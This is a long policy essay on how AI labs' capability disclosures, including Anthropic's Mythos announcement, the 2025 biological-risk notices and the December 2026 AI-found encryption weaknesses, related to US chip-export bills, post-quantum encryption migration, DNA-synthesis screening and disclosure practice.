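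David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought the approach was backward. He argued that China's developers should depend on American chips, because bans push them towards Huawei and help it improve. Feith replied that China had built up its own high-speed trains, solar panels and drones without comparable American controls, so its drive for self-sufficiency would continue either way. Those examples show that China doesn't need export controls as a reason to build its own industry, but controls could still add to that effort. Beijing complicated both positions by telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and later to pause their H200 orders. Feith thought some officials there might be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other means.

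FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the model-theft bill, says China gets around the chip controls through distillation, copying American models instead of training its own. Effective distillation would make the model-theft bill more important, but it would also mean that the chip bills gain less time than Feith's figures imply. Supporters can fairly say that Congress should pass both kinds of bill to be safe, but each bill's advocates have a reason to exaggerate the problem it addresses.

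The four bills are only a moderately good response to Mythos, because they depend on several uncertain steps and most of the benefit would arrive years after the danger. That does not make chip limits a bad policy. Feith's main concern was that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily, and the bills address that far more directly than they address hacking.

### Anthropic was lobbying for chip limits in February

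Anthropic had argued for limits on chip exports to China well before it announced Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reports that in February 2026 Dario Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then, privately, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. Warren told reporters afterwards that they had discussed "keeping high-tech chips here in the U.S." and AI safety. She also announced that she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would introduce a Senate version of OVERWATCH.

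Amodei probably did not prompt that bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already passed its version in January, and Warren described hers as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included that measure in its defence bill in 2025, but the White House and Nvidia got it removed. Still, Amodei's visit shows that Anthropic was actively supporting chip limits two months before it disclosed the capability that Feith later used to argue for them.

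Anthropic's motives are mixed, as they were in the dispute over regulatory capture. Khawam points out that chipmakers profit from selling to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, so Anthropic stands to gain from a ban that would cost Nvidia billions. Amodei has also given a security reason, comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and he asked Congress for a tax on ultra-wealthy AI executives, which would not obviously benefit him.

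Anthropic's remark in April about keeping America's lead therefore linked a new problem to a position it already held, much as one would expect from Signé's review. Anthropic made the link openly, and nothing suggests that it timed or shaped the disclosure to help the bills. Its practical response to Mythos, Project Glasswing, did not involve chips.

### Votes and cosponsors before and after Mythos

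If Mythos helped the chip bills, they should have gained support faster after 7 April than before. The available counts show little sign that they did.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, despite opposition from Sacks and about a dozen conservative influencers, who had posted very similar attacks on it within two days. Two of the posts contained the same typo. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act that month. On 22 April, when Mythos was two weeks old and prominent in the news, the committee passed MATCH by 36 to 8 and the model-theft bill by 43 to 0 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026).

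The committee dealt with 22 measures that day and passed ten of them without a vote against, including a bill on how long prosecutors have to bring an export-control case, so a unanimous vote was not unusual. Only two of the 22 drew more opposition than MATCH. MATCH also drew more opposition than OVERWATCH, but it is a different bill, with costs for equipment makers and friendly governments, so the difference doesn't mean that enthusiasm for chip limits had fallen. Still, the votes show no surge in support that Mythos could explain.

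OVERWATCH began with six cosponsors in December and had 15 by the January vote, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so its support more than doubled in about five weeks, before the Mythos announcement. MATCH began with ten cosponsors, five from each party, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) later counted 28, of whom 19 were Republicans. That increase may not be due to Mythos, because successful bills usually gain cosponsors over time and MATCH had only five days to gain any before the announcement.

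Politicians who explained their support usually gave reasons other than Mythos. Banks introduced the Senate version of OVERWATCH in late April with five cosponsors, and he and four of them issued statements about an arms race with China, lost jobs and copied technology. None mentioned Mythos, although it would have been an easy example. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by Senator Pete Ricketts' office on 2 April, already made a complete case for that bill, with long supporting quotations from nine experts and groups.

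The bills advanced in July. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that senators were adding OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security to their version of the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls the move a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry. Mythos may have helped at this stage, since members at the closed briefing on it had concentrated on America's advantage in computing power, according to CyberScoop's source.

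But the GAIN AI Act had entered the Senate's defence bill the previous October, before anyone outside Anthropic could have heard of Mythos, and Chip EQUIP had entered a similar package in 2024. Other events in 2026 also concerned chips more directly. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China. At the end of May, the Commerce Department had to clarify that Chinese companies needed a licence to buy Blackwells through their foreign subsidiaries, which Feith took as a sign that the companies had been doing so for months.

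Getting into the Senate's text was also not enough. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled over issues including its cost and the war with Iran. In late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that three conservative groups were still pressing House leaders to take up the three bills.

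### The scandal at Nvidia

In November the bills got a more familiar kind of focusing event: [sourced event]. The American government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China get restricted chips.

The effect on Congress was quick. On 10 November, Reuters reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the affair made the bills more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Two days later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he favoured limits and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The second report lists four of Feith's six bills and does not mention Mythos.

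The most telling change came from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who had presided over the June hearing at which Feith cited Mythos and asked for the six bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he first signalled support for chip restrictions on 3 December, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang, according to Faisal. Scott's approval was reportedly the last that the measures needed to go into the defence bill. Nvidia's resistance had weakened too. Banks complained at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to favour it.

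The leaders' agreement is not yet law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 per cent. Scott may have had other reasons for endorsing the bills, but he went almost eight months after the Mythos announcement without endorsing them, then did so within a month of the Nvidia story. If either event prompted his endorsement, it was much more likely the scandal.

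The scandal also fit the bills better than Mythos did. If people close to Nvidia's partners are helping chips reach China, a rule that makes companies track their chips is an obvious remedy, and so is a limit on renting them abroad. Connecting the Chip Security Act with Mythos takes a long chain of reasoning, but connecting it with the November scandal takes only a step or two, because its sponsors wrote it to stop smuggling.

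Negotiators weakened some provisions. They cut OVERWATCH's ban from two years to 18 months. In MATCH, they replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission, which matters to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines. These concessions concerned commerce and diplomacy, and nobody appears to have asked what 18 months would mean for defenders trying to repair their software.

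### State laws, data centres and open models

Other campaigns of the period have much weaker connections to Mythos. One prominent example is the attempt to override state AI laws. In late 2025 Trump wrote that "there must be only One Rulebook", warning that America would lose its lead over other countries if 50 states made their own rules. Congress left the idea out of that year's defence bill, and Trump then signed an order against state laws he considered burdensome, all months before Mythos.

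A laboratory did influence the argument through lobbying. After meeting Amodei in February, Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina told Axios that Amodei believed Congress should not override state laws unless it had "something to follow" them, and Tillis said he agreed. This condition concerned an existing proposal and was unrelated to any model's capabilities.

Overriding state laws would not repair any software and could make matters slightly worse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report certain safety incidents. If Congress removed such laws without replacing them, officials would depend even more on what companies chose to disclose. A federal law that included testing or reporting duties would address the danger better, but because of those duties rather than the override.

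It is mostly critics who link Mythos to limits on building data centres. Fortune reported that some in the industry blame Amodei's warnings for public hostility to new data centres. Refusing permission for a data centre would slightly slow the growth of computing power in one place, but every existing model would keep running elsewhere.

Feith did propose restricting the equipment inside data centres in the same testimony that cited Mythos. He wanted Congress to strengthen the Commerce Department's power to keep out Chinese power inverters, transformers, servers and other equipment, in case somebody had tampered with it or could control it from abroad. He gave the proposal only two short paragraphs, although it fits the danger of hacking at least as well as his six bills do, since equipment with a hidden weakness is easier for anyone to attack, with or without an AI model.

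Limits on open-weight models, the downloadable kind that Yann LeCun wanted to protect, would fit better in principle because nobody can monitor a copy on a hacker's own computer. None of the six bills would impose such limits. The model-theft bill defines the models it protects as closed-source, so it would neither restrict nor help an American company that publishes its weights.

### Canada and the European Union

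Foreign governments drew their lesson from the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Two days later, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this "can happen with overreliance on certain models", according to Axios. He added, in a candid description of policy entrepreneurship, "You'll hear me say this over and over again."

The European Union started its "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, apparently before the order and therefore not in response to it. The initiative aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including American AI and cloud companies, and to build far more data centres and chip factories in Europe. The shutdown gave its supporters a vivid example of that dependence, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, spoke of avoiding "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers".

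The European plan addresses the risk of another such shutdown well. If Washington restricts an American model, a hospital in Lyon that relies on a European one will still have it. But the European model has to be good enough, and that is the difficult part. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to worry the Trump administration, and that for some purposes foreigners might turn to Chinese models as a backup. American officials would presumably consider a shift to Chinese models a poor result from an order meant to protect national security.

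The plan does much less about the danger that Anthropic disclosed in April. European companies run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, and building a data centre in Europe does not fix the flaws in that software. A European model that could find such flaws would help, but it is years away at best, and access to Mythos would have helped sooner.

The MATCH Act, part of Feith's package, gives allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones before Washington acts without them. The most important ally is the Netherlands, a member of the European Union. A Dutch minister who has just seen American technology switched off without notice may be less willing to cooperate, although the order and the bill are unrelated.

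### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

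The demand is older than Mythos. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The companies have since made many more public warnings, which a plaintiff can quote in court. But the warnings at the centre of this suit are broad warnings about human survival, so the suit is only loosely connected to a disclosure about software flaws.

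A halt would somewhat reduce that narrower danger. If the five developers stopped, none would produce a better hacking model than those they already had, and defenders could catch up. But the existing models would remain, and so would the flaws they can find. A California court could not bind developers in China, who by most estimates were months behind and would keep going. Feith would regard that as a reason to pass the chip bills first. The plaintiffs could answer that the companies say they fear what they are building, and that a rival's recklessness has never been a strong defence for a company's own.

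## When a remedy already exists: encryption and biological risk compared

In December 2025, the proposal to move federal networks to encryption that quantum computers cannot break was a poor answer to Anthropic's espionage disclosure. It became the obvious remedy a year later, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption itself.

Biological risk, too, had an older remedy, as specialists had wanted for years to require companies that sell custom DNA to check every order. In 2025 both companies warned that they could not rule out a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. But the government was already revising its rules on DNA orders by then, and the rules remained under revision for months afterwards.

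### How post-quantum encryption works

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be listening to. They rely on a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. In RSA, the oldest method still in wide use, a computer multiplies two huge primes and publishes the product, and an attacker has to recover the primes. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a known point G on a curve to itself k times and publishes the result, Q = kG, and an attacker has to find k from G and Q. For the most common curves, which use 256-bit numbers, the best publicly known method on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than anyone can perform. The same mathematics supports digital signatures, which confirm who sent a payment or a software update.

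A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations, as the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that no known quantum method solves quickly. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, a user publishes a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, where s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. Anyone could find s with school algebra if b didn't include the errors, but nobody knows a fast way to find it when they are added.

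### The warnings of December 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for protecting America's classified and military networks. On 2 December 2026 it advised the owners of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

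On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so fixing a programming error would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery.

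Both companies now aim to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected, with critical systems finishing sooner. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

### An old remedy that fits

Post-quantum encryption reduces harm in only a few steps. Once an organisation replaces a weak algorithm with one based on different mathematics, attackers can no longer exploit the weakness in anything the organisation encrypts from then on. But the replacement does not protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Some old equipment also cannot run the new algorithms. For systems that have to wait, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA suggested larger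 versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

The new standards may also prove weaker than expected. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research on attacking lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, although the method posed no practical threat. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. If later work seriously weakens lattices, organisations will have to switch again. Otto notes that the NSA's advice therefore stressed the ease of replacing an algorithm as well as its strength.

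Almost all of the remedy predates the disclosure. A rule already in place would require new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Google had set itself a target of 2029. In June 2026 President Trump had signed an order to speed up the federal move, though reports of its deadlines differ. Otto says it moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say agencies still have until 2035 overall, but the most important systems must change how they agree keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031.

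The disclosure therefore mostly added urgency, and its timing was convenient. In July, Anthropic had published weaker results, including an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet used to protect real systems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who responded that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since the world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms.

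It is much too early to say whether the replacement will succeed, because all the evidence about the public response comes from a few days in early December. Companies have announced new dates, and NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring old algorithms, but nobody knows how many organisations will keep to either.

### Guesswork and the fall in bitcoin

Since the announcements named no algorithms, people who use encryption had to guess which ones were weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of the guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably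 broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might be safe for now.

Others were calmer. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency asked organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

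Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers may call a system "broken" even when defeating it is still impractical. If an attack cut the work needed to defeat a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, they would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Nobody outside a small group knows whether the real finding is of this kind or much worse.

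Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, and its price fell by as much as 14 per cent after Prince's posts, from about $59,300 to $50,900, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in value within a day. By 5 December bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level of 4 November, according to *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (Inquisitr, 2026). By these figures, it had already lost more than a quarter of its value between 4 November and Prince's posts, so his warning can explain only part of the fall.

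*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the complaint, "Imagine doing this about a natural disaster." A government that warned of an earthquake without naming the city would cause much the same confusion. But naming an algorithm carries a risk that naming a city does not, because it tells attackers with capable models where to look. The companies had a good reason to hide their method, but a weaker one for hiding the algorithm's name, because Valsorda and others had published a plausible guess within a day or so.

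The confusion could also make the remedy more disruptive. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush an upgrade that needs years of planning and testing, and take important systems offline in the process.

### The NSA's other proposal

The government was also considering a response that fits much less well. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the NSA had sent AI companies proposed rules for research on code-breaking. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. At the NSA's request, Anthropic had stopped such research in October, Google had effectively stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be compulsory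 or who would enforce them.

Limiting what customers can do makes sense because it keeps a dangerous ability from people who might misuse it. The case for restricting researchers is weaker, because doing so would reduce the danger only if foreign laboratories could not make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind, and Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The pause has also stopped the companies that found these weaknesses from looking for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the government was right to decide who sees such work because it has such a strong interest in encryption.

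The idea dates back to at least 1981, when a study group of the American Council on Education endorsed a voluntary scheme for sending the NSA papers on cryptography before publication, after the agency became worried about academic research. In the 1990s, the government tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up. A codebreaking agency also has its own reason to want to see such research first, since it could exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

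A single disclosure therefore gave new force to two old aims, better encryption and government control over research into breaking it.

### What the companies could not rule out in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had ruled out this capability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had the capability.

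One reason for the caution was a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet. A better plan on paper is still far from a weapon, and the averages are imprecise because there were so few participants.

OpenAI issued a similar notice on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under its safety framework, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

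Both companies responded to the danger by adding systems to detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic also tightened security to make its model harder to steal. These measures suit the danger but cover only the companies' own products. Someone who cannot get help from Claude can try a model with weaker safeguards, so a protection that works regardless of the model used would be valuable.

### Checking orders for DNA

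Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make the sequence they specify and mail it to them. Companies that screen orders use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and their staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The company can then ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

Screening DNA orders suits the danger described in the 2025 notices reasonably well, because a model's advice does no harm until somebody uses it to make a physical substance, and screening acts at that point. But it works only if most suppliers take part and their software recognises dangerous sequences. It does nothing about dangerous material that people can obtain without ordering DNA, or about the chemical and nuclear weapons that Anthropic's threshold also covered.

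Companies had begun screening voluntarily long before chatbots became a concern. Several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010, but participation remained uneven. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an FBI-approved test in which they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36.

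Concern about AI had already advanced this policy once, when President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a screening framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the framework in April 2024. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened. This requirement covered many customers without a new law, but suppliers willing to lose federally funded business could ignore it, and private buyers could still order from those suppliers.

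### Did the 2025 notices change screening policy?

On 5 May 2025, 17 days before Anthropic's notice, Trump signed an order that was mainly about risky experiments on pathogens. It also gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, and called for stronger enforcement. The office missed its early August deadline and still had no replacement at the end of 2025, which left suppliers and researchers unsure what the government would require.

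The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, proposed that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers with robust screening. It also called for enforcement in place of voluntary promises, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Trump had asked for the plan in January, and the proposal closely followed his May order, so the plan's release six days after OpenAI's notice does not establish a connection. Anthropic's notice may have strengthened the case while officials were drafting, but nothing in the plan shows that it did.

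Congress had older proposals too. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have made screening compulsory, but it did not pass. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers. The notices may have helped to attract sponsors, but the bill's main idea was at least two and a half years old. It would also be hard to credit the notices with later progress on the bill, because Congress had a newer reason to worry about AI after Mythos in April 2026.

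In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed compulsory screening, as part of a broad biotechnology law. The law's main purpose was to help European companies compete, so the proposal is weak evidence that warnings from American laboratories had changed anyone's mind.

In the first eight months, the notices immediately changed the companies' own safeguards but had little visible effect on screening. The outcome for encryption was different, partly because the government was already accelerating the remedy for encryption and rewriting the rules for screening.

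### Why encryption moved faster

Five differences might explain the contrast:

| Possible cause | Encryption | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| A finished standard | Yes, since 2024 | Partly: guidance existed, but the federal rules were under revision |
| An agency in charge | Yes for federal systems, no for many private ones | No single agency with power over all suppliers |
| Somebody with a reason to pay | Often: an organisation that upgrades protects its own data | Weak: a supplier pays, and the public gets most of the benefit |
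| An organised expert community | Yes | Yes |
| A flaw that somebody can demonstrate | Yes, but the public has not seen it | Yes for gaps in screening, no for the danger from the models |

A finished encryption standard clearly helped, because officials could tell organisations exactly what to install. Biology also had technical work to draw on. The health department updated its guidance in 2023, and an international standard for screening followed in 2024. But there was no settled federal rule, and its absence resulted from political choices as much as it caused delay.

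The difference in authority looks more important. The NSA can set requirements for national security systems, and NIST's standards guide most civilian ones. The small White House science office that was revising the screening framework cannot regulate private suppliers, so it had to work through the agencies that fund research. Even a good framework would have left privately funded orders to the suppliers' discretion.

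Cost probably matters too. A bank that upgrades its encryption protects its own customers, while a DNA supplier that screens carefully pays for staff, delays legitimate orders and may lose business to a less careful competitor. Compulsory screening would remove much of that disadvantage, so responsible suppliers have a reason to support it. An executive at the security company Keyfactor told Otto, however, that some operators of critical infrastructure may lack the money and staff to upgrade their encryption as fast as the threat requires.

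Expertise alone cannot explain the difference. Both fields had specialists with proposals ready, like the earthquake specialists in Birkland's study, and biologists had been refining theirs since before 2010. Organised experts may be necessary for a government to adopt a plan, but they are not sufficient.

The remaining possibility is that encryption weaknesses are easier to demonstrate. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the July attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours, so Anthropic could send the code to anyone who wanted to check it. For subtler attacks, experts must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right thing. Nobody can safely demonstrate that a model enables a novice to make a biological weapon, so the companies could only say they had not ruled it out. Officials can postpone action far more easily when a risk is only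 possible than when someone has shown them a working attack.

But gaps in DNA screening were easy to demonstrate, and the influenza test did not produce a binding law. Another demonstration did lead to a repair. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's developers on updates before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. The developers could make that repair themselves, but it would take a government to make every supplier use the software.

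Two cases are too few to separate these five causes, because encryption had the advantage in four of them and there was no clear difference in the fifth. The disclosures also differed in kind, since one reported a discovery and the other an inability to rule something out. In addition, the encryption remedy already had an order behind it from six months earlier. If encryption had lacked any one of these advantages, the response might have been the same or might not have happened.

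Bitcoin may soon offer a better comparison. It depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so it probably shares whatever weakness the companies found, and its developers can use the same published standards as everyone else. Its owners have a strong financial reason to upgrade, but no agency or company can order the change. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000, partly because it expected decentralised decision-making to slow the upgrade. If Bitcoin upgrades much later than the banks, the most likely explanation will be that nobody is in charge of it.

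## What laboratories can change in how they disclose

The December 2026 announcements specified which encryption organisations should install but not which algorithms were weak, so people guessed. A developer writes the disclosure, chooses its first readers and decides how much outsiders can check, though it cannot control what others do with it. Each of these choices makes it easier or harder to attach an unrelated proposal. Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they often find dangerous flaws in software that only somebody else can fix.

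### The practice in software security

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw, allows a set time for a fix, and then publishes the details even if no fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

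There is decent evidence that disclosure pushes software makers to fix flaws. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made its maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021, and makers fixed 351 of them. Makers also got faster at fixing flaws, though Project Zero's deadlines were not the only pressure on them.

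Coordinated vulnerability disclosure only partly suits AI capabilities. With a software flaw, there is usually one maker who can repair it, and the researcher who found it can publish if the maker stalls. When a laboratory discloses what its model can do, thousands of other organisations may have to act. The laboratory is also disclosing a danger in its own product, so no outside researcher holds it to a deadline.

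A developer can still set itself a deadline. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within a week of reporting a flaw which product the flaw affects and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details. If even a name might help an attacker, as with the weak encryption algorithms, a developer could at least promise a date for publishing the name.

### One warning, written twice

In April 2026, Anthropic described particular flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but also warned that the "fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". Almost any security policy can claim to reduce a danger described like that. A narrower warning, based on the same announcement, might have read:

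> Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and can often write working attacks on them, with almost no human guidance. Anthropic, eleven partners and about 40 other organisations can use it now. We expect other developers to have similar models soon. Our evidence comes from tests, not real attacks, and does not show how many of these flaws a criminal could use. Software makers need to fix flaws faster, and users need to install the fixes.

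Most of the proposals that followed Mythos could have claimed to answer the broad version. Fewer can claim to answer the narrow one without further argument:

| Proposal | Broad warning | Narrow warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the maintainers of free software to fix flaws | Fits | Fits |
| Give defenders the model first | Fits | Fits, if they use the time to make and install fixes |
| License the most capable models | Fits | Partly: it could delay similar models at home but would repair nothing |
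| Limit chip exports to China | Fits, as national security | Only if the limits would delay a similar model while defenders still need the time |
| Move to post-quantum encryption | Fits, as national security | Does not fit: new encryption would not repair mistakes in other programs |
| Protect children from chatbots | Can claim to fit, as public safety | Does not fit |

People can still cite a narrow warning for other purposes. If the warning had been narrower, David Feith would still have had a case for chip limits, but the senators he addressed could have seen more easily which steps he had left out of his argument.

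Little direct evidence shows that narrow warnings lead to better policy. The June 2026 executive order, which followed a more specific disclosure, stayed much closer to the subject of hacking than the December 2025 hearing had. But the comparison is weak evidence, because officials spend weeks drafting an order, while members at a hearing can ask about whatever they like.

Narrow warnings also attract less attention, and a policy window may not open without some alarm. They can mislead if the developer tested for only one danger and readers assume it looked for others and found none. A sentence on what the developer did not test would help prevent this misreading.

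### Naming the remedy and who must act

A disclosure that includes a workable remedy gives officials an alternative to broad precaution while the policy window is still open. The December endorsement of post-quantum encryption did this well because it referred to finished standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI set target dates for their own systems.

The Mythos announcement was less helpful on this point. Anthropic promised to work with security organisations on recommendations that would "potentially" cover seven subjects, from software updates to standards for regulated industries. The subjects were sensible, but a hospital director or a member of Congress could not have learned from the list what to do immediately. Separate instructions for software makers, their customers and legislators would have been more useful, even if they had asked legislators only to pay for repairs to free software.

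Naming a remedy too early can commit people to the wrong one. When a developer cannot yet tell how large a danger is, as with the 2025 notices on biological weapons, it should say which findings would justify stronger measures. It should also say so if it has no remedy to offer beyond its own safeguards.

### Who hears first

Anthropic privately told the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux about flaws in their software before it announced Mythos. This step closely follows coordinated disclosure, and the evidence for private notice in software applies to it fairly directly.

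Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with American officials before the announcement, and many of its partners had used the model for several weeks. The partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that several bills would restrict. Nothing suggests that they misused their early knowledge. But anyone who hears early has time to prepare a proposal and to describe the problem in a way that makes the proposal look natural. People who hear later must respond to a description that others have already accepted.

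A developer can reduce this advantage without giving up the early warning. It can send technical details only to those who will fix something, brief critics and both parties' committee staff on the same day, and later publish the slides and a list of whom it briefed. Publishing these takes little effort, but some officials may refuse a briefing they know will become public, and the slides show only part of what people discussed.

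### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer's narrow description helps only if people believe it. In June, officials restricted two of Anthropic's models over a bypass the company considered minimal, as Crosman reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (2026). An outsider with enough access could have told officials whether the company was right.

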